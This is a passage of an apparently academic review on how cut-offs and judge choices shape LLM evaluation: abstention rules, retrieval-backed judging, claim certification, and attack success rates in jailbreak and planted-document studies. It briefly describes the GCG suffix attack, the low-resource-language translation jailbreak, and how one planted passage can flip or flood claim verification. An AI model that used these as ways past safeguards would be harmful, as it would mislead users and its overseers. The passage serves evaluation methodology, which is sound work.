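A system can also ask for human review when several models disagree, instead of when one score falls within a band. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) proposed this for safety-critical judgements in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*. In their imaginary clinic, which assesses patients before surgery, one model plays the anaesthetist and lists a patient's risks. Other models play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own lists from the same record. An adjudicator model compares the lists and scores their agreement from 0 to 100. A score of 90 or more counts as high, 70 to 89 as medium, 40 to 69 as low and anything less as very low.

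The score is a weighted sum of five parts, and a separate rule covers critical risks. If the anaesthetist's list omits a major one that the specialist's evidence supports, the total can't exceed 69 and the case goes to a person. Critical risks make up 30 per cent of the score, and one major omission limits that part to 0.4 out of 1. Without this rule, a list that was perfect in every other respect would still score 82, a medium grade.

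The rule can't catch a risk that both models miss. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen for years. High oxygen levels under anaesthetic can then cause severe and sometimes fatal lung damage. If neither model picks up the drug, their lists agree and nobody reviews the case. If each model misses 10 per cent of such risks independently, both miss 1 per cent. If they tend to overlook the same entries, both could miss up to 10 per cent.

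Disagreement can also trigger unnecessary reviews. The adjudicator takes off points if the anaesthetist's list says "low oxygen" without a figure, although an anaesthetist would know what that means for the operation. The instructions don't specify how many points to take off, so Clegg and colleagues want ordinary program code, not a language model, to do the calculations. They don't report how many errors the score caught, because they regard such figures as specific to the model. Their cut-offs are therefore as untested as 0.45 and 0.65.

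### Looking again with search results

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a system that looks for more evidence before it gives up. A judge model decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct, without access to a reference answer. The system measures the judge's uncertainty as

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the judge assigns to "True". U is zero when the judge is certain and highest when p is 0.5.

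If the uncertainty U is at or below a cut-off, the system accepts the judge's verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the new uncertainty is at or below a second cut-off, and abstains if not. Badshah and colleagues describe the remaining cases as ones for human review, but in their experiments they left them out.

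In one example, the judge was asked whether "Chad" correctly answered the question of which North African country has a plain green flag. It marked the answer correct, stating that Chad's flag is solid green, but changed its verdict after it was given search results about Libya's former flag. The system searches only when the judge is uncertain, so it does not check mistakes the judge makes with enough confidence.

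The researchers used labelled answers to set the two cut-offs. For each possible pair, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculated an upper limit for the true error rate with 95 per cent confidence. They chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping this limit within the target. If none of the accepted verdicts are wrong, 59 are enough to meet a 5 per cent target.

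This calculation is valid for a pair of cut-offs chosen in advance, but with 1,000 labelled answers, the search here could try up to a million pairs. With the simplest correction for a million tests, a pair needs 328 accepted verdicts, instead of 59, without an error. The table gives the share of verdicts accepted when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both wrote and judged the answers, with corrected figures in brackets.

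| Error target | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% (1%) | 2% (0%) | 87% (0%) | 4% (0%) |
| 15% | 91% (64%) | 24% (0%) | 100% (93%) | 49% (0%) |
| 20% | 100% (93%) | 82% (5%) | 100% (100%) | 74% (30%) |
| 25% | 100% (100%) | 100% (80%) | 100% (100%) | 96% (72%) |

On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, relaxing the target error rate from 10 to 20 per cent raised coverage from 2 to 82 per cent. The jump was large because 22 per cent of the judge's verdicts were wrong overall, so the system could meet the 20 per cent target by dropping only the least reliable ones. To meet the 10 per cent target, it had to find verdicts with less than half the usual error rate, which the uncertainty score could rarely identify. On TriviaQA, only 16 per cent of all verdicts were wrong, so the system met the 20 per cent target without abstaining.

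For 10,000 NQ-Open answers, human review at three minutes per case would take 90 hours with a 20 per cent target and 490 hours with a 10 per cent target.

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected cut-offs for their main results, although only the corrected ones come with a proof. They argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring pairs of cut-offs accept almost the same verdicts, and they note that average error rates stayed within the target in every test. The first point is reasonable, but the averages are weaker evidence because the guarantee is about how often a single set of labelled answers leads to cut-offs whose error rate exceeds the target.

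It is also unclear how much the search results helped. With a 20 per cent target on HotpotQA, the system accepted 5 per cent of verdicts without a second look and 74 per cent with one. The paper states that no version without retrieval exceeded 7 per cent, but its table gives 57 per cent for a version that gave the judge the second prompt without search results. Most of the gain may therefore come from the second prompt, possibly because a judge told to rely on search results but given none is more likely to call an answer wrong.

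The cut-offs still worked after the search results changed. About three months later, the researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and many of the top three pages were different. With the old cut-offs, average error rates stayed within the targets and coverage changed by no more than 6 percentage points.

### Three ways to measure the judge's uncertainty

Badshah and colleagues also compared the formula for U with two scores that need training. One comes from a probe, a small network that predicts from the judge's internal states whether a verdict is correct. The other comes from an adapter, a small add-on to the judge that is fine-tuned to make the same prediction. The table shows uncorrected coverage with a 10 per cent error target.

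| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for U | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| Probe | 14% | 7% | 82% | 2% |
| Adapter | 70% | 28% | 94% | 44% |

The adapter did best on all four datasets, with the largest gains on the two hardest. It wasn't always best at other targets. With a 5 per cent target on TriviaQA, the formula accepted 12 per cent of verdicts and both trained scores accepted almost none. The trained scores also require labelled examples and access to the model's internal states, and companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide those states.

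A better score can increase coverage without more review, but so can a change in the labels. With a larger judge on NQ-Open and a 15 per cent target, coverage was 56 per cent when a language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. It was zero when the labels required an exact match, because correct answers that were worded differently counted as wrong.

### Contested and unknown claims

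Another search is most useful for a claim that the documents don't address. If the documents contradict one another, it may only return more conflicting documents. A single score can't distinguish these cases. In Cordon-MAS, for example, a claim's support is 0 if no other document agrees with it, whether the others contradict the claim or never mention it.

Koomullil (2026) scores support and contradiction separately in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*. An entailment model compares the claim with each retrieved passage, and the system records the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction. In a worked example, the cut-offs are 0.70 for support and 0.50 for contradiction, which gives four possible states. The last column of the table adds an action that would suit each state.

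| Support | Contradiction | State | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | below 0.50 | supported | certify |
| below 0.70 | 0.50 or more | contradicted | reject |
| 0.70 or more | 0.50 or more | contested | send to a person or report both sides |
| below 0.70 | below 0.50 | unknown | search for more evidence |

Subtracting the contradiction score from the support score would erase the difference between contested and unknown claims. A contested claim with 0.80 for both scores and an unknown claim with 0.10 for both would each get 0.

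Koomullil also proposes releasing the claims that pass instead of withholding the whole answer. In the worked example, a medical answer contains five claims: a diagnosis, a recommended drug, how often to take it, a statement that the patient's allergies make the drug safe, and a follow-up schedule. The evidence contradicts the allergy statement and is inconclusive about the schedule, so the system drops both. It also drops the drug recommendation, because a rule allows it only if the allergy statement has support. The diagnosis and the dose frequency remain.

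The answer now includes how often to take a drug but no longer includes the drug's name, which shows why the rules need care. The dose frequency should have depended on the drug, just as steps in Rubin-Toles and colleagues' maths solutions depend on earlier steps.

Koomullil tested the method on HotpotQA by inserting contradictions into the material. The method caught all of them, with a false-block rate of 6.4 per cent. A method based on text similarity had a false-block rate of at least 26.6 per cent when it caught them all. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, revised the hypotheses over several versions of this test, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

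The method is vulnerable to planted documents because the highest score from any single passage decides a claim's state. One planted passage that contradicts a true claim can change it from supported to contested. If people review contested claims, an attacker could fill their queue with true claims.

### Stating a claim with a caveat

A caveat leaves the decision to the reader, so it should give the reason for the doubt. "Two documents give different dates" tells the reader what to check, while "this may be inaccurate" could apply to any claim. If a program will process the claims, the caveat has to be in a separate field that the program takes into account.

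For some flagged claims, the best caveat is a condition from the source. Many errors in the legal reports that Li and colleagues tested involved citing a real law but leaving out a condition or claiming more than the law allows. The researchers had a model revise 72 reports in two ways. In one, they told the model only which sources the checker couldn't find. In the other, they also told it where the report had misdescribed a source or used it to support too strong a claim.

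They then scored each citation from 0 to 1 on whether the source exists, whether the description is faithful and whether the source supports the claim, and multiplied the three scores together. A report's trust score is the average of these products over all its citations. It rose from 0.74 to 0.81 with feedback on missing sources and to 0.89 with the full feedback. The score for the amount of legal evidence in the reports fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.45 and 0.42 respectively, so the model removed some material as well as correcting it. The same kind of automatic check supplied both the feedback and the final scores, which may exaggerate the gain.

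### When a score is missing

A system may also lack the information to compute a score. Many systems then use a default value, which can determine the verdict before any cut-off applies.

*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps readers judge news articles. It looks up each website in a list of trust scores, and one of its filters selects sources that score at least 0.7. A website that isn't on the list gets 0.0, so a small, unrated local newspaper gets the same score as the least trustworthy site possible. A cut-off of 0.1 would still exclude the newspaper, so a threshold sweep would not reveal the problem.

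*LegalCiteTrust* uses the opposite default for two of its three scores. If the checker can't judge whether a description is faithful or whether the source supports the claim, that score counts as 1.0. For example, if a report cites ten real laws and the checker can fully judge only six, with an average score of 0.70, the other four count as perfect and raise the report's trust score to 0.82. Leaving them out would give 0.70, and counting them as zero would give 0.42. A report with no citations gets 1.0. Li and colleagues intend the trust score to cover only the citations a report contains, and they measure the amount of evidence separately. The highest trust score in their main comparison, 0.91, went to a product whose reports contained very little legal evidence.

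A system can work out whether the missing information could change the decision, instead of choosing a default. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this on emergency department risk scores. A language model reads the patient's notes and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest scores that are still possible.

One of these scores, HEART, is for patients with chest pain. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk. Suppose the notes account for 2 points, and the only unknown is a blood test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate, and the system requests the result. If the notes account for 0 points, the total can't exceed 2, so the risk is low whatever the test shows and the system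 doesn't request the result.

Vera Zúñiga compared this with two simpler rules on 1,200 invented cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes, and a program simulated the doctor's answers to the questions.

| Rule for missing findings | Correct risk category | Questions per case | Patients placed in too low a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all of them | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
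| Treat them as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |

Asking only the questions that mattered halved the doctor's workload without reducing accuracy. The size of the reduction depends partly on the cases, because Vera Zúñiga made sure the notes left the category open in half of them.

In a harder version, the simulated doctor couldn't answer 10 per cent of the questions and got 5 per cent wrong. Treating missing findings as normal then gave the correct category 88 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for asking only the questions that mattered. Accuracy alone would favour treating missing findings as normal, but that rule was more dangerous because it put 8.4 per cent of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3 per cent for asking. When asking failed, it mostly left the category open, which counted as incorrect.

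The notes were invented and tidier than real ones. The documented facts were enough to determine the category in only 52 per cent of 584 published case reports, so real notes may require more questions.

The same test would work for extracted claims. In Cordon-MAS, a claim's risk score can't exceed its influence, so the system can certify a claim with an influence of 0.4 without knowing its support. If the influence is 0.8 and the support is unknown, the score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so all three verdicts are possible. A search for other documents that address the claim could settle which one applies.

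## How should a safety evaluation report its dependence on cut-offs?

An attack success rate depends on two kinds of cut-off. The system's own cut-offs determine which claims it uses and so how it answers. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether each answer counts as a success for the attacker, often by scoring the answer and comparing the score with another cut-off. A published figure such as 2.1 per cent is the result for one combination of these values. Readers can't tell from it whether a slightly higher cut-off would have given the same result or one three times as high. They also can't tell whether the developers tried several combinations and reported the best.

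### The same answers at several judge cut-offs

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, judged the same set of responses in different ways. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using an attack called GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to each request. One judge, GPT-4o with a short prompt, rated the harm in each of the 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6 per cent if ratings of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3 per cent if only ratings of 5 counted, which is the cut-off some published studies use.

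The first author also labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes, again 4.6 per cent. The judge and the author often disagreed about which responses had succeeded, so the matching totals support the cut-off of 3 less than they seem to. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.65. That value implies that they had only 32 of their 48 successes in common, and that the judge's 16 false positives and 16 misses cancelled out in the total.

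A second judge rated harm from 0 to 10. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 10, so the attack success rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent at every cut-off that Wan and colleagues tried. Researchers who used only this judge could have concluded that judge cut-offs hardly matter.

The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite counted 4.4 per cent of Llama-2's responses as successes and 1.9 per cent of Llama-3's. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, counting 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. The author's own labels gave 4.2 and 5.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't show whether moving one judge's cut-off would also have changed the ranking. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges on 10 attacks and 25 models, and also warns that their disagreements can change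 rankings.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a much larger gap for an attack that translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. The attack succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, and 2.7 per cent according to one that scores how useful the response is. The researchers read 50 responses selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

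The second judge rates how specific and how convincing a response is, both from 1 to 5. If the response isn't a refusal, its score is

(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,

and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. A response with two middling ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5, so it fails, but it would succeed if the rule were "0.5 or above". It would also succeed if someone skipped the rescaling and divided the sum of the ratings by 10, which gives 0.6. This kind of mistake is easy to make, and Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier thesis describing their judge left the rescaling out of its equation. A report should therefore give the scale of the score and say what happens to a score equal to the cut-off.

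Some judges have an uncertain band too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes one, JADES, whose published cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 sort attacks into failed, partially successful and successful. For yes-or-no verdicts JADES uses the 0.25 cut-off, so partial successes count as successes, whereas they would count as failures with a cut-off of 0.75. If an evaluation reports how many attacks fall into each of the three groups, readers can work out the success rate under either cut-off.

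### How judge errors affect low success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing the two-year survival rate under one treatment in a medical trial with the three-year rate under another. A comparison has the same flaw if one system's rate counts answers with any harmful content and the other's counts only fully harmful answers.

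The second condition is hardest to meet when success is rare. Let v be the true share of answers that are harmful, h the share of harmful answers that the judge counts and f the share of harmless answers that it counts by mistake. The measured rate is then

v × h + (1 − v) × f.

Suppose v is 2 per cent, h is 90 per cent and f is 2 per cent. The measured rate is then 3.8 per cent, and more than half of the apparent successes are mistakes. If another system's style is harder for the judge to read and f rises to 6 per cent, that system's measured rate is 7.7 per cent, even though it is equally safe. Lowering the judge's cut-off raises both h and f, and for a well-defended system the increase in f usually affects the measured rate more.

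Repeated attempts magnify these mistakes. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if any of several responses passes the judge. If a judge wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report success for about 63 per cent of requests after 100 attempts each, even if no response was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each, without any attack. The refusal-phrase judge counted all 50 requests as successes, and the usefulness judge counted half.

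Researchers need human labels to measure how often a judge is wrong, but the results can depend on the cut-off used to choose which responses to label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 labels on a five-level scale and counted level 3, partial compliance, and above as harmful. To save effort, the researchers labelled only responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had scored above 0.5. By their counts, 1,437 of these (22 per cent) were harmful, although the percentages printed beside the harmful and harmless counts are swapped. Some of the attacks try up to 10,000 variations per request, which gave harmless responses many chances to be scored above 0.5 by mistake and enter the sample.

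Four other judges often did little better than chance on these responses. But StrongREJECT had wrongly counted all the harmless ones as successes, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary sample. The researchers correct attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of counted successes that people confirmed. This removes false positives but can't add harmful responses that scored below 0.5, because nobody labelled those. The labels also can't be used to test a StrongREJECT cut-off of 0.4. Researchers who want to compare cut-offs need to label a random sample from every part of the score range.

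Yu and colleagues had three people check 100 of their judge's verdicts on Cordon-MAS and other systems. They report two disagreements and conclude that the published rates are slightly too high. In both cases, the judge counted an answer as endorsing the planted claim and the people found it unclear. But their table of counts shows only one disagreement, in the opposite direction. They also print two prompts for the judge, and only the longer one includes a rule that hedged mentions such as "some studies suggest" count as endorsements. With only five endorsements in 241 answers, reclassifying one answer would change the attack success rate by a fifth.

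### Reporting rules from medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem in diagnostic tests, which turn a measurement such as a blood level into a diagnosis. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks researchers to define each cut-off, give the reason for it and say whether they fixed it in advance or found it by exploring the data. It asks the same for the reference standard, the trusted method for determining who is ill. The equivalent in a safety evaluation is the judge. Researchers must also explain how they handled unclear and missing results, which correspond to flagged claims and missing scores. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline* (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to AI systems, adding items on topics such as the data, the system under test and fairness.

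In *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2017), Levis and colleagues measured the bias that can arise when authors choose which cut-offs to publish. They compared the published results of 13 studies of a depression questionnaire with the full patient data from those studies. Eleven had published results at the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six had done so at any other relevant cut-off. The published results and the full data gave similar sensitivity at 10, but differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at other cut-offs.

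The differences arose because authors tended to publish cut-offs that worked well in their own samples. They reported lower cut-offs when the questionnaire missed many patients at 10, and higher ones when it caught nearly all patients. As a result, sensitivity in the combined published results rose over part of the range as the cut-off became stricter. This is impossible in a single group of patients, because a stricter cut-off cannot detect more patients. If each developer of a claim filter reports only the cut-off that suits its own test set, a review of their papers will have the same bias, even if every number in them is correct.

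Official rules for testing AI are less specific. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. That term could cover both pass marks for a whole test and cut-offs on individual scores. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools. Neither document requires or recommends reporting results at neighbouring cut-offs.

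Wan and colleagues recommend stating the judge's prompt, model version and cut-off, and repeating comparisons with a second judge. Nguyen and colleagues add that researchers should say whether the rate counts individual responses or requests with at least one success. Current practice falls well short of these recommendations. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

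### Reporting results under every defensible choice

A cut-off fixed in advance can still be arbitrary. In psychology, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced a method for handling arbitrary choices in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The researcher repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and reports all the results. They applied it to a study that linked women's fertility to their religious and political attitudes, where the choices included how to estimate the fertile days and which participants to exclude. Some combinations gave statistically significant results and others didn't.

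For Cordon-MAS, a small version could combine three certification cut-offs (0.35, 0.45 and 0.55), three word-overlap limits (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6), two Gate rules (strict and relaxed) and two judging rules (counting or ignoring hedged mentions), for 36 combinations. Only 18 need new answers, because each set of answers can be scored under both judging rules. The report would give the attack success rate and the share of unattacked questions answered for all 36, and show which choice changed them most.

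The main objection is that someone has to choose which options to include. If 30 of 36 combinations give an attack success rate below 5 per cent, that doesn't mean the true rate has an 83 per cent chance of being below 5 per cent. A developer could raise the proportion by adding options that make no difference, such as three cut-offs in a range with no scores, and a critic could lower it by adding options that nobody would use. The method is therefore better for finding which choices matter than for estimating a rate, and developers should still name in advance the combination that will give the main result.

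### The dispute over summary measures

Researchers who want to avoid choosing a cut-off often report the area under the ROC curve, which gives weight even to cut-offs that nobody would use. The alternative is to fix a low false-alarm rate, such as withholding 5 per cent of true claims, and report how many false claims the system withholds at that point. The two measures can disagree about which scorer is better, as with these invented examples:

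| Scorer | Area under the curve | False claims withheld if 5% of true claims are withheld | If 25% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 62% | 70% |
| Q | 0.85 | 0% | 100% |

Scorer P gives 60 per cent of false claims a higher risk score than any true claim, but doesn't separate the other 40 per cent from true claims. Scorer Q gives 10 per cent of true claims a higher risk score than any false claim, mixes another 10 per cent in with the false claims, and scores the remaining 80 per cent below every false claim. Q has the larger area under the ROC curve, but a user who can lose at most 5 per cent of true claims can't use it to reject any false ones.

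Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) argue for the second measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a paper on attacks that reveal whether a person's data was used to train a model. An attack that identifies a few people with near certainty is a serious threat to privacy, even if it does no better than guessing on everyone else. Such an attack can have an area under the curve close to 0.5.

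Hand (2009) raises a different objection in *Measuring classifier performance*. He shows that, if each classifier uses its best cut-off for every ratio of severity between the two kinds of error, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) averages the losses with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. AUC then compares two classifiers under different assumptions about how bad each error is. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply in *A coherent interpretation of AUC* that the problem comes from assuming the best cut-off is always used. If the cut-off is instead drawn at random from the scores, AUC measures expected loss consistently across classifiers. The reply is mathematically sound, but few developers would draw a cut-off at random.

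The case for the area under the ROC curve is strongest when there are few labels, because the area compares every true claim with every false one, while the fixed-rate measure depends on a few extreme scores. Suppose a developer has 100 true claims and sets the cut-off at their second-highest risk score, so that the system withholds one of them. The measured false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, but the rate on new claims could plausibly be between 0.2 and 5.4 per cent.

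The area is therefore suited to early comparisons between scorers, before anyone has decided what share of true claims the system may lose. The fixed-rate figure is more useful once that limit is set and there are enough true claims to measure it. A limit of 1 per cent requires thousands of them.

Neither the area under the curve nor a fixed-rate figure shows how a cut-off already in use performs on new data. Kumar and Sahaym's scorer still had a large area under the curve on the padded medical documents, but its existing cut-off missed nearly all the planted ones. A fixed-rate figure could also have looked good, because calculating it means choosing a new cut-off for the padded documents. The failure shows only in the error rates at the original cut-off, so a safety evaluation needs to report those too.

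### What one success in 50 attacks can show

In the main test of Cordon-MAS, one of 50 answers on SciFact endorsed the planted claim, a rate of 2 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 10.7 per cent. (Yu and colleagues call this a Wilson interval, but the values match the exact binomial method. Wilson's method gives 0.4 to 10.5 per cent.) If a higher certification cut-off led to three endorsements on the same questions, the rate would be 6 per cent, with an interval from 1.3 to 16.5 per cent. The two intervals would overlap too much to show which cut-off is safer.

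Because both cut-offs are tested on the same questions, a better comparison uses only the questions whose outcome changed, as in McNemar's test. If the cut-offs were equally safe, each change would be equally likely to go either way. With two changes, there is a 50 per cent chance that both go in the same direction. With six, the chance that all do is about 3 per cent, and six is the smallest number that brings it below the usual limit of 5 per cent. The number of endorsements would therefore have to rise from one to at least seven before a test on 50 questions could show a difference.

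Detecting smaller differences takes many more questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, a researcher would need about 1,140 questions at each cut-off if each were tested on a different set. About 400 would be enough if both cut-offs were tested on the same questions and every change went in the same direction.

Shao's results show why it helps to compare two versions of the cut-offs on the same questions. On the test questions, the three global cut-offs retained 97.3 per cent of usable claims (interval 95.3 to 99.0) and the rules by question type retained 99.7 per cent (98.7 to 100). These intervals overlap, but Shao also used a paired bootstrap, which draws new sets of questions at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and compares both versions on each set. The difference was 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.4 that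 excludes zero, so it was probably not due to chance.

Raising the certification cut-off on claims with stored scores can only add certified claims, so no test is needed to decide which cut-off certifies more false ones. The choice depends on how many of the added claims are false. Suppose 40 claims score between 0.35 and 0.45 and four of them are false, a rate of 10 per cent with an interval from 2.8 to 23.7 per cent. With the earlier losses of 10 for a false certification and 0.5 for flagging, certifying is better than flagging only when the risk is below 5 per cent. The best estimate favours the lower cut-off, but the interval includes 5 per cent, so the developer should label more claims that score between 0.35 and 0.45.

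A sweep covers many cut-offs, so intervals calculated separately for each one understate the uncertainty about the whole curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the whole curve with 95 per cent confidence. For the share of false claims certified, the band's half-width is √(1.84/n), where n is the number of independent false claims. The band extends 14 percentage points either side of the measured curve with 100 false claims, 9 points with the 210 planted claims from Cordon-MAS's main test, and 4 points with 1,000.

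Claims from the same question are rarely independent, so a bootstrap should resample whole questions and keep their claims together. If the developer picks the best cut-off from the sweep, the bootstrap should repeat that choice in every resample, or its intervals will leave out the uncertainty from that choice.

Running a system twice can also give different results. Yu and colleagues report two attack success rates for undefended RAG on SciFact, 62 and 54 per cent, both from 50 questions with the same model and random seed. On HotpotQA, Cordon-MAS had a rate of zero in the main test and 6 per cent in the experiment with parts removed, again with the same seed. These gaps are as large as many of the effects a sweep is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore run the system several times at one cut-off before attributing any difference to the cut-off.

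### A reporting table for two systems

The table lists what an evaluation should report, with entries for two systems. The results for Shao's system are for the three global cut-offs on the test questions unless otherwise noted.

| Item | Cordon-MAS | Shao's medical system |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off values | 0.45 and 0.65 on the risk score | Support 0.35, conflict 0.55, conditional acceptance 0.30 |
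| When and on what data they were fixed | Not stated; justified from the formula | Tuned on 314 development questions, then used unchanged on 319 test questions |
| Other cut-offs and rules | Word overlap above 0.5; ten documents per search; two contradictory Gate rules | In the version with rules by question type, 141 constants of unexplained origin |
| What counts as an error | A model judges that the answer endorses the planted claim; two different prompts printed | The claim isn't usable according to automatic labels, which reviewers confirmed on 73 of 100 items |
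| Share of claims in the uncertain band | Under 5%; no figure for planted claims | No such band; share accepted with conditions not given |
| Flagged claims and missing evidence | Flagged claims left out, like rejected ones; refusals count as successful defences | Conflicts disclosed; no answer in any of 633 trials with the evidence removed |
| Threshold sweep | None; one extra result, with the Auditor removed | Each cut-off moved by 0.05; a separate sweep of the support cut-off |
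| Harmful errors | 2.1% of answers endorse the planted claim | No unsupported critical claims on the main measure, 4.9% on the supplementary one |
| Useful output lost | 40% of unattacked questions refused; share of true claims withheld not given | 2.7% of usable claims lost |
| Intervals | 0.8 to 4.8% for attack success | Bootstrap intervals for the main measures; up to 1.2% for the zero result |
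| Repeated samples | On SciFact, 1 of 50 answers in one sample and 46 of 98 in another | One test set, with separate results for 78 questions from new sources |

The most important gap in Cordon-MAS is the missing sweep of cut-offs. The easiest gap to fill is the share of planted claims in the uncertain band, which requires only a count if the verdicts were stored. The two SciFact samples matter more than the overall interval of 0.8 to 4.8 per cent, because that interval covers only the chance variation expected if every sample came from the same source. The second sample's rate is almost ten times the interval's upper limit.

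Shao reports much more, but mostly about the three global cut-offs rather than the constants behind his best action accuracy. His interval for the zero result is based on 306 critical claims and assumes they are independent. An ordinary bootstrap would have given an interval from zero to zero, because resampling data that contain no errors can't produce an error.

His test set is also not fully independent of the training set, because 241 of its 319 questions share a source web page with training questions. On the 78 questions whose source and evidence text were both new, the global cut-offs retained 94.2 per cent of usable claims, compared with 97.3 per cent overall. The action accuracy of the rules by question type fell from 90 to 77 per cent, mostly because of one source of research abstracts. The paper doesn't report how much the test questions overlap with the development questions.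 That overlap would matter more for cut-offs tuned on the development questions.

If developers published each claim's score, label, verdict and question, readers could recompute the verdicts at any cut-off and fill in most of such a table themselves. They would still need the system itself to see how its answers change. Attackers could use the scores to learn how to write false claims that fall just below the cut-off, but those who can query a system may be able to learn this anyway, and Yu and colleagues have already published their formula and both cut-offs. Developers who still consider the risk too high could give the scores to an outside evaluator and publish only the sweep.
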